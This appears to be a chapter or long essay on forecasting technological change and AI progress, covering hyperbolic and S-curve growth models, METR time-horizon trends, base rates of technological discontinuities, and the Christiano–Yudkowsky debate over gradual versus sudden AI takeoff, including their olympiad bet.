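Growth can also be faster than exponential. In the equation dy/dt = a·y^(1+b), with b above zero, the percentage growth rate is a·y^b, which rises as y grows. Dividing both sides by y^(1+b) and integrating gives y^(−b) = y0^(−b) − a·b·t, so y = (y0^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b). The quantity in brackets falls linearly with t and reaches zero at t = y0^(−b)/(a·b), where y becomes infinite.

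For example, let y0 = 1, a = 0.02 and b = 0.5, so that growth starts at 2% a year. Then y = (1 − 0.01t)^(−2). It reaches 4 in year 50, 16 in year 75 and 64 in year 87.5, with each quadrupling taking half as long as the last. It reaches 10,000 in year 99 and becomes infinite in year 100. An exponential curve starting at 2% growth would reach only about 7 by year 99. People call the faster curve hyperbolic. Since no real economy can become infinite, anyone who fits a hyperbola to one knows that the fit must fail before the date when the curve becomes infinite, but not how long before.

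### The singularity and the S-curve

In 1983, the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and human affairs become unrecognisable the "singularity". According to Fisher and Severini, he was more certain that this would happen than of how, and thought the technical route was unpredictable and unimportant. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he argued that it would happen because technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines will design better ones, and nobody will want to let a rival get there first. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. The argument from rivalry is the most useful for a forecaster, because it explains why people might keep a trend going when it becomes expensive or dangerous.

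The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to make a stronger argument for the acceleration. He accepted that each individual technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But engineers then move to a new one, as they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors, and he argued that each new S-curve is steeper than the last, so that together they form an exponential curve. Kurzweil called this the Law of Accelerating Returns, traced it back through human technology and the evolution of brains to the Big Bang, and used it to predict a singularity in the mid-2040s.

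Kurzweil's argument is reasonable for computer chips, where people have counted the transistors, but it gets much weaker the further back it goes. No single unit can measure both the first living cell and the telephone, so he relied on lists of milestones. The people who compile such lists know far more about recent events than about distant ones, so the milestones would crowd together towards the present even if nothing had sped up.

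Much of Kurzweil's data came from Theodore Modis, who became his most persistent critic. Modis holds that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. That describes the dispute fairly, and the table above shows why the early figures can't settle it.

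Modis had trouble finding the ceiling himself. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at around 92% and still rising. An S-curve was a suitable choice, since a share of the population can't exceed 100%, and Modis had said the figure was only notional. But if someone with his experience can miss the ceiling by 20 percentage points when everybody knows there is one, it's hard to trust an S-curve for something like technological progress, which may have no ceiling.

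Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, stacked S-curves as Kurzweil did but came to the opposite conclusion. They fitted a sum of S-curves to a running count of notable AI systems since 1950, assuming that each wave of AI research rises, levels off and gives way to the next. They found that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024, and expect it to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another. Kurzweil expects such innovations to keep arriving, so the forecast of a fade assumes the absence of what he predicts. Their method was also bound to produce an end date, because every curve in the sum has a ceiling, and the number of notable systems is a poor measure of what each of them can do.

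One reason given for preferring S-curves is that an S-curve fitted the number of papers on large language models better than an exponential did. But an exponential is just an S-curve with an extremely high ceiling, so being able to lower the ceiling will nearly always improve the fit a little, whether or not a real limit is near.

Kurzweil and Modis drew on much of the same data, so their disagreement came from different beliefs about the course of history. Fisher and Severini think this is typical of disputes over AI. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who don't. The two camps differ on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini argue that science can't prove any of the possible answers, and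 that the same beliefs can also influence methods that look neutral. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. But in the more recent survey only 31% of those asked replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who answer such a survey probably already take transformative AI seriously.

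Fisher and Severini reached their conclusion by reading what prominent people have written. This is good evidence that beliefs about history appear in the arguments, but it can't show how much those beliefs cause the disagreement. Fisher and Severini may also be too quick to say that science has no answers. They cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. This is a measurement, and it supports the skeptics, but it doesn't settle the argument in their favor, because for decades companies kept Moore's Law going by hiring more and more researchers. Whether that can continue depends partly on whether AI can do research, which people can also test.

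### Ten thousand years of output

Some forecasters have looked for long-run patterns in population and economic output. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population since the birth of Jesus. Their curve reached infinity in 2026, and they gave the date, evidently as a joke, as Friday 13 November. The curve fitted nearly two thousand years of population growth quite well, but it failed almost immediately afterwards. Growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

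In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) repeated the exercise with economic output, which he thought was a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. His series runs from $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He calculated the starting figure by multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence.

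He also explained why growth might speed up. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output. Better technology doubles it again, because everybody can use the same idea at once, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output is then 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase after the first generation's fourfold one. Growth doesn't speed up this way in Robert Solow's standard model, which assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of investment. Roodman points out that Solow thereby built steady growth into his model.

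To account for events such as plagues and wars, Roodman added random shocks to his hyperbola and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Output exploded before 3000 BCE in one of them and still had not exploded by 5000 CE in others. When the simulations started from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of output never exploding was 1 in 10^69. That figure is absurd because the calculation accounts for bad luck and imprecise estimates but not for the possibility that the whole model is wrong, which is surely far more likely.

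Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing the next figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while the four since 1990 were all low in the simulated range. The industrial revolution was therefore more sudden than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower.

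Starting from the slower growth of the last two decades, and keeping everything else in Roodman's model, moves the projected date of infinite output 13 years later. His comments on a later critique put b at about 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy should raise its growth rate by 46%. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the next doubling took 13 years, the one after it 9, and so on, output would become infinite in about 2060, near the end of his range.

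He didn't believe in the infinity. He called his model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, but added, "That and a dollar will buy you an apple." When he included natural resources that growth depletes, the model projected a collapse instead of an explosion. He concluded that the world economy may be much less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that if it does explode again, AI is the most plausible cause.

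*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives 2047 as the median year. Roodman now presents the model as an outside view for challenging the expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. This stretches the term, because he has only one world economy, observed at many dates, and no others to compare it with, as Seymour Fox could compare Kahneman's team with other teams.

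Growth in the leading economies has not sped up since the late nineteenth century, plausibly because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Before that, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs a growing population, and faster growth needs one that expands along with output. If machines could do the work of researchers, people could build more of them as output rose, and the feedback between output and ideas would resume. Because the process behind the hyperbola stopped more than a century ago, a forecaster has reason to take the curve seriously only if they think machines could restart it.

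### Jumps, and the trouble with ancient figures

The economist Robin Hanson fitted a different shape to similar data in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He was writing during a stock market boom and wanted to know whether a longer history than the usual century could justify such high share prices. In his preferred version, the economy has passed through three modes of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles about every 6.3 years once industry takes over completely. If the next jump in the growth rate were as large as the earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks.

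Hanson's curve missed the data by an average of 1.7%, against 10% for a hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But his curve has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. It has done less well as a forecast so far. Hanson put the doubling time around 2000 at roughly 15 years and expected it to shorten as the industrial mode took over, but output took about 19 years to double after 2000. He also calculated that if industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1996 or 1976. There are too few past transitions to expect the timing to be accurate.

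Hanson took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad DeLong. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses DeLong's figures, and finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. The same history can therefore look like a smooth acceleration or a series of jumps.

Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the ancient figures are too weak to choose between hyperbolic growth and a one-off change around the industrial revolution. A well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer found that the population growth rate had risen in proportion to population. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The better-founded series Garfinkel examined, some of them from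 archaeology, were weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. He concluded that a one-off change explained the evidence at least as well.

An error in a single population estimate could reverse the ancient trend. Kremer used figures of about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On these numbers, population growth accelerated from 0.037% a year before 1 CE to 0.061% a year afterwards. If the figure for 1 CE should be 50% higher, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slows instead. An error of that size is quite possible, because hardly anyone counted populations at the time.

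This also undermines Scott Alexander's claim, in his post *1960*, that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have graphed growth up to his own time and predicted infinity in about the early twenty-first century. No Egyptian had those figures. Modern scholars estimated them, sometimes using theories about how populations grow, so their agreement with the hyperbola may partly come from the theories.

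The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under Garfinkel's post that if we throw out the unreliable figures for 1 to 1500 CE, we lose evidence both for and against a smooth acceleration, and have to ask which story was more plausible to begin with. He favoured the hyperbola because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than three separate exponentials, and because growth clearly did accelerate after 1500, when the records improve. Another commenter thought simplicity a weak argument, since historians can describe specific events that caused the jumps. Christiano replied that historians can describe so many such events over the last ten thousand years that being able to do so is weak evidence for distinct jumps.

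Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, Kremer's value. Any b above zero eventually leads to infinity, so rejecting Kremer's value doesn't reject explosive growth. Roodman also complained that people on both sides compared curves by eye. Any curve fits the data if the errors can be anything, so a proper test has to state how large the errors should be and check that the data don't stay on one side of the curve for centuries. Yet he conceded that growth may well come in jumps, that all of the jumps may be behind us, and that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics might not beat informal argument.

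Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the ancient evidence. A curve that fits Bronze Age population figures is only weak evidence for an economic explosion. But his objection doesn't favour steady growth either. The best-documented change in the series is the industrial revolution, and very little in the figures from before 1700 would have led anyone to expect it.

### How much the window matters

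Recent data on AI are much better than ancient census figures, but the period chosen can still change a forecast a great deal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures each model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It also gives several doubling times, which depend on when the data begin. The last column of the table below extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5 to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

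| Data since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Month-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

All three dates are based on the new set of tasks, an exponential curve and the same starting point, so the choice of window alone moves the forecast by nearly a year and a half.

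The table also shows the effect of changing the tasks. METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the trend became steeper. The 2019 row didn't change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The individual figures are rough. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take.

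A longer window has more data, but it may mix periods in which different things drove progress. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six data points, a poor reason to abandon a five-year trend. The same post predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Whether or not that prediction is right, it's better to choose a window by what drove progress than by how well the line fits, because knowing the cause helps forecasters see what would change the trend.

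*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction. It puts some trust in trends in computing power on similar grounds, because the economics of hardware explains them. It also notes that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its calibration against, and recommends bringing in historians of technology, among others, to challenge shared assumptions.

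So far the short window has done better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster's month-old predictions for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Extended from Claude Opus 4.5, the slow trend reaches about 8 hours by the end of March 2026 and the fast trend about 14. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested that month.

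A later revision was small by comparison. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions the correction of a modelling error, and METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says this correction lowered the time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut delays a forecast by about a month.

A more serious difficulty is that METR has nearly run out of tasks that the best models fail. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Until it has longer ones, it can't tell whether the horizon is still doubling every three months or has begun to level off.

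## Base rates and the details of the case

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a discontinuity, meaning a jump in performance far above the earlier trend, by asking how often other technologies have jumped and then adjusting for what sets the current one apart. The growth curve alone doesn't show whether a jump comes next. In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (2021), the transcript of a days-long online argument, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues tried to make such an estimate for AI and disagreed about both steps.

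Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part, illustrated the method with a stranger called Alice. A random sentence generator produces the claim that she has a fake skeleton hidden in her home, and you know only that she is a real person living somewhere in the United States. You should give the claim less than 10%, since most people have no such skeleton. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise the figure a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. (Shah has a machine generate the claim because a friend who brought up Alice's skeleton would probably have had a reason.)

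Bayes' rule gives the size of each adjustment. The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 5% of people have a fake skeleton, the odds that Alice has one start at 1 to 19. If skeleton owners are fifty times as likely as everyone else to run a haunted house, learning that Alice runs one raises the odds to 50 to 19, a probability of about 72%.

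### Fifty technologies

For AI, Shah started by assuming that about 5% of technologies make a sudden leap that matters. The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied in a comment on the transcript that his own count had given a much higher figure. For an earlier post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he had picked 50 technologies that he thought were a random enough sample and noted whether each one's history plausibly contained a discontinuity, and how big it was.

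Sempere answered yes for 19 technologies, maybe for 13, and no or probably not for 18. He rated the jump as big in 12 cases, or 24% of the list: aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, the polymerase chain reaction (a way of copying DNA) and, as a maybe, the transistor. Hearing aids, condoms and roller coasters apparently improved without a jump. The list also includes perpetual motion machines, for which he answered no.

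Shah went through the 12 and doubted about half of them. Petroleum use suddenly rose sharply, for example, but he wanted to know whether heating a home or travelling a long way had suddenly become easier. Radar improved quickly because governments poured money into it during the war, and he thought steady progress per dollar would produce the same pattern. The type of transistor Sempere had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than the type it later replaced. Another commenter added that computing power per dollar had grown at practically the same rate before and after that transistor's invention in 1959.

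Printing stayed on the list, though for a different reason. Sempere had suggested that Europeans took a Chinese technique and applied it to a much simpler script. A commenter replied that the two groups of printers almost certainly had no contact, and Sempere conceded the point. On a generous reading of Shah's replies, about five of the 12 count as the kind of jump that matters for AI, which would put the rate at 10%. Sempere's own range was 8% to 24%.

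Some of these disagreements come from judging the same change from different points of view. Sempere defended his entry for radar by saying that each wartime set was only a little better than the one before, but that the whole series came fast enough to ruin the German submarine campaign. An engineer plotting the improvements might call them continuous, though a submarine captain probably wouldn't.

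Shah objected mainly to how the 24% was used, not to particular entries on the list. He thought it was quite reasonable as the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history. But he and Yudkowsky's side were arguing about a jump at one particular point, when AI reaches roughly human ability, and the chance of that must be much lower. He also thought that after 60 years of work on AI, people had probably found most of the easy improvements, that nobody could name a likely cause of a jump in advance, and that the jump in dispute was far bigger than those on the list.

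### Jumps measured in years

The research group AI Impacts made a more careful count. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures a jump by how many years the extra gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If the record for the longest bridge had been rising by 5 metres a year, and this year's new bridge beat it by 505 metres, the extra 500 metres would make the jump worth 100 years.

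For each trend, researchers at AI Impacts collected figures, decided what shape of curve the trend had been following, and calculated how far each new record lay above that curve. They then judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to count as a clear departure, and noted the circumstances (*Discontinuous progress investigation*). In 37 trends, they found ten events that each added more than a century's worth of progress at the old rate (*Discontinuous progress in history*).

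One was the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s. Grace (2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of the trend in size, using Royal Navy warships for comparison because there was no complete series for the largest ships. It was a commercial failure. A boiler explosion killed six people on the maiden voyage, and when the ship later hit a rock, it was too big to repair by the usual methods. Another was the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells about 40 kilometres into the air, roughly six times the previous record, but did little for the German war effort. A technology can jump a long way on some measure without changing much else.

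The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a different sort of jump. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years but couldn't carry enough fuel to get across. Their range grew gradually until it was just long enough, and the fastest crossing time then fell from more than four days to about 16 hours.

Ten events in 37 trends comes to 27%, but this is weaker support for Sempere than it appears, because AI Impacts had looked for trends that might contain jumps and offers its result only as a loose upper bound on how common they are. One event can also cause jumps in several trends at once. In a comment on Sempere's post, AI Impacts said it had investigated eight of his 50 entries and found jumps in three. Excluding the one that Sempere had marked as a maybe, that is three in seven, or about 43%. AI Impacts still concluded that the true rate was probably much lower, because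 an entry such as "robotics" covers many separate technologies, and a jump in any of them would count. Elsewhere, AI Impacts calls the base rate for all technologies "extremely low", and adds that many people disagree with its view of AI.

So the rate depends heavily on whether someone counts whole industries or single products, and nothing about AI decides which is correct.

### Working the sum

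Suppose a forecaster accepts Sempere's 24% anyway and wants the chance of a big jump in AI in the next ten years. If the jump is equally likely to come in any of ten decades, that chance is 2.4%. Sempere also estimated that a technology that ever jumps has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year, which gives the same result over ten years (24% × 1% × 10 = 2.4%).

She then learns something that is five times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't, perhaps that several laboratories have started hiding their results. Out of 1,000 such decades, 24 contain a jump and 976 don't. If laboratories hide their results in half of the decades with a jump and a tenth of the others, she would see this in about 12 decades with a jump and 98 without. Her new estimate is 12 out of 110, or about 11%.

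A different reference class changes the answer a good deal, even with the same evidence:

| Reference class | Share with a big jump | Chance in one decade | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's strictest count, 4 of 50 | 8% | 0.8% | 4% |
| His full list, 12 of 50 | 24% | 2.4% | 11% |
| Six military technologies on his list, 3 of 6 | 50% | 5% | 21% |

The military technologies are nuclear weapons, rockets, radar, submarines, bladed weapons and cryptography. Someone who thinks of AI mainly as a weapon might well choose this class. But they could just as easily add aviation, which would make the base rate four out of seven.

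The assumption about the decades matters even more. If progress in AI depends on investment, and most of the investment is happening now, a jump is more likely in the next decade than in one with little investment. If half the total probability falls in the next decade, the starting figure is 12%, and the same evidence raises it to about 41%. Nobody has measured the factor of five either. The calculation is still useful because the forecaster has to write down which guesses her answer depends on. It also helps her avoid counting the same thing twice, as she would if she chose the military class because AI is powerful and then raised her estimate for the same reason.

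### The bookshop

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought it was a mistake to start from the average for all technologies. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he compared it to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. Once you know what kind of shop you are in, the average for all shops is useless. He argued that advanced AI would be a general intelligence, and that human beings, who are also general intelligences, have already taken over the world. The first steam engine and the first telescope didn't take over the world, but he saw no reason why that should affect how brains work.

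This is a good argument against a lazy choice of reference class, but it leaves very few cases to count. A bookshop customer has been in plenty of bookshops, whereas we have only one case of general intelligence. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for small samples puts the chance of another success at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n cases. One takeover in one case gives 2/3. If chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins also count as intelligent, there has been one takeover in four cases, and the rule gives 1/3. Yudkowsky himself thought the data were too scarce for an outside view.

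Shah accepted that some details should override a base rate. Someone in 1800 who heard that people would one day build a bomb able to destroy a city might have assumed it would be a larger version of an ordinary bomb, and thought any stranger effects unlikely. If they then heard that it would use entirely new physics, they should have become much less sure. Shah wanted to know what the equivalent was for AI, and saw no sign that human-level AI would be anything other than current AI scaled up.

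Holden Karnofsky had the more practical worry that if he gave a leap in AI more than a 5% chance because it depended on unknown facts about the world, he would have to do the same for every start-up that claimed to be about to revolutionise its industry. The investor Peter Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical products, and Karnofsky thought none had come close to achieving them. He may have been forgetting the rocket company SpaceX, but one success among many attempts would still support a low starting probability.

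Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that old inventions can be informative even if they are physically nothing like AI. They show how rarely people have great insights and which way people tend to err about new machines. Bensinger replied that in 1800 neither fact would have helped anyone estimate the power of a nuclear bomb nearly as much as some very rough physics. That is true, but it assumes that somebody has the rough physics, and in 2021 there was nothing comparable for AI that both sides accepted.

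### The Wright Flyer and the first reactor

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been arguing about this for years. Both think advanced AI could be catastrophic, but Christiano expects warning signs in economic data first. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

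Christiano argues that when a technology promises large returns, many people work on it and find the easy improvements early. By the time anyone can build a machine that changes the world, somebody should already have built a slightly worse one that nearly did. If so, a forecaster can follow the trend and mostly ignore which laboratory is ahead and what design it uses. Yudkowsky answers that the slightly worse machine may have nearly all the parts but almost none of the effect. He gives the example of the Wright brothers, who had built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew under its own power at a slightly lower speed.

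The Flyer helps his case less than it seems to. Its first flight, in December 1903, covered 120 feet, while the brothers' glider had covered more than 600 feet the year before. The engine was new, but the flight was not a jump in distance. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the Flyer a week later, and Christiano argued that it had to become much better before it mattered to anybody. By then aviation was an industry, with many people making small improvements. He thought so few people had been trying to fly in 1903 because there was little money in being first.

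Nate Soares, who also worked with Yudkowsky, suggested that the two men disagreed about when AI's equivalent of the Wright Flyer would appear or had appeared. On his reading, Yudkowsky thought it was still to come, while Christiano thought it had arrived in 2012, when an image-recognition program called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin, and that what remained was slow work like that of getting from the Flyer to the airliner.

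Yudkowsky's best example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes. After n rounds, the reaction has changed in size by a factor of kⁿ. If k is 0.999, after 10,000 rounds the reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size. If k is 1.001, it has grown to about 22,000 times its original size. Yudkowsky said that an hour before the pile could sustain a reaction, it almost could, but it produced hardly any power. If an AI that improves itself has a threshold like this, the version just below it gives very little warning.

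But Fermi's team did have a warning. As k approaches 1 from below, a pile multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − k), which is 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. The physicists counted neutrons as they added layers, plotted a quantity that would fall to zero when k reached 1, and extended the line. They expected to reach the threshold at about the 56th layer, and they built 57. Extending the trend worked well because they knew enough physics to choose the right quantity. A plot of the power output of earlier piles would have been flat, and extending it would have given no warning. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could say with any confidence what the right quantity was for AI.

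A commenter on the 2021 discussion suggested that forecasters could also check in advance whether the theory behind a technology exists before people build it. Thomas Savery patented his steam engine in 1698, but Sadi Carnot didn't work out the theoretical limits of such engines until 1824. Early engineers relied on trial and error, and their engines were terrible. The designers of the atomic bomb had the theory first, and the commenter called the first bombs close to the physical optimum. That was an exaggeration, since the Hiroshima bomb split less than 2% of its uranium. Still, it is plausible that a technology starts closer to its limits when the theory comes first. This rule favours Christiano for now, because people have mostly built AI systems first and tried to explain them afterwards.

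Yudkowsky suggested that people who like smooth graphs may seek out industries and measures that produce them. World output is smooth because it adds up so many things that a leap in one of them hardly shows, even if that leap is about to kill everyone. Christiano responded by challenging him to name any technology other than nuclear weapons that had behaved the way he expected AI to, and Yudkowsky said the Wright Flyer was an equally good example. Christiano added that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of today's dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

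Yudkowsky had some reason to distrust the measures. In the same exchange, Christiano estimated how far DeepMind's Go-playing programs had been ahead of the trend. He first guessed about six years, then "like 5 years", and then looked at ratings. The strongest version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead. Christiano lowered this to about ten to account for faster hardware and for games between programs, which tend to inflate ratings. His estimate had doubled in one conversation, though it was still a tenth of what AI Impacts requires for a large jump.

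Yudkowsky also argued that assuming smoothness fails in other cases. He said Apple could offer practically unlimited money and still not find anyone 90% as good as Steve Jobs, even though billions of people have nearly the same kind of brain. Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same discussion, answered that ordinary statistics would predict this, because people near the top on several traits at once are extremely rare and large markets magnify small differences in ability. Yudkowsky suspected that his opponents were deciding after the fact which things ought to be smooth.

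Christiano similarly complained that he kept hearing events had vindicated Yudkowsky's view, but could get hardly any predictions from Yudkowsky beforehand. Christiano himself guessed that OpenAI's new programming assistant, Codex, would soon earn under $10 million a year and then double its earnings annually, which would bring it to less than $160 million a year after four years. In late 2025 a single rival assistant, Cursor, was earning more than $1 billion a year. Growth was much steeper than Christiano had guessed, but it came through a long series of gradually improving products, which was his main point.

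### Gold at the olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which they clearly disagreed and which would resolve before the end of the world. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8% for at least one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

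In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet and no tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. There was some confusion over whether the AI had to exist by the end of 2025 or before the contest. Christiano had asked for the stricter reading in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market eventually resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

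Yudkowsky's Brier score of 0.71 is better than Christiano's 0.85, but both are far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. One commenter under Christiano's post said 30%, which scores 0.49, and when asked for his reasoning he said it was "just an intuition". Christiano did better on the hardest problem, the last of the six, which OpenAI's model and a rival from Google DeepMind both missed that summer. Both models solved the other five.

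Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Had no AI won gold, the observer should have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Yudkowsky would need five wins like this one in a row to pass twenty to one. Even two to one may overstate the evidence. Commenters objected that neither man had spent long on the question, so the result might reflect a few hours of guessing more than their theories of technology, and Christiano largely agreed.

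He had also written down beforehand how a gold medal would change his views. It would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff in AI from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he didn't think it would be strong evidence against his method of extending trends, because machine proofs, the subject of his boldest recorded forecast, had almost no trend to extend. He also didn't think it would test his belief that crowded fields progress smoothly, since few people had been working on machine proofs. He was uneasy that most specialists in deep learning probably agreed with Yudkowsky or would have given a higher probability.

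### Inventions that several people made

Historians and sociologists have better evidence on whether a forecaster can ignore who does the work. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will combine them. If they were right, one inventor's setbacks have little effect on when an invention appears.

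In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that simultaneous discovery is the normal case. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have had several discoverers if other researchers hadn't stopped working when they heard the news. Of the 264 multiple discoveries he examined with Elinor Barber, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that chance would produce much the same pattern. If 1,000 blindfolded pickers each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, then on average two people will reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, which is very close to Merton's figures. But nobody will reach for 368 of the apples. The figures that seem to show that discoveries are inevitable are therefore also compatible with more than a third of them not happening in the period. Lists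 of multiple discoveries can't settle the matter, because they leave out the discoveries that no one made.

The discoverers may not have been fully independent either. Sempere's entry on cryptography led to a discussion of public-key encryption, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages over a line that others can read. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method in 1976, but British intelligence had found one earlier and kept it secret, and a student named Ralph Merkle had worked out a clumsier version. According to one commenter under Christiano and colleagues, Diffie hadn't read Merkle's work and was certain that such a method was impossible, but knowing that Merkle thought otherwise bothered him so much that he kept working on the problem until he solved it.

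Simultaneous invention also doesn't imply smooth progress. Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same cheap way of making aluminium in 1886. Sempere rates this as a big discontinuity, and Shah thought he was probably right. If either man had died young, the price of aluminium would still have collapsed at about the same time. This supports Christiano's view that forecasters can ignore individuals, but not his view that change comes gradually.

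### Keyboards

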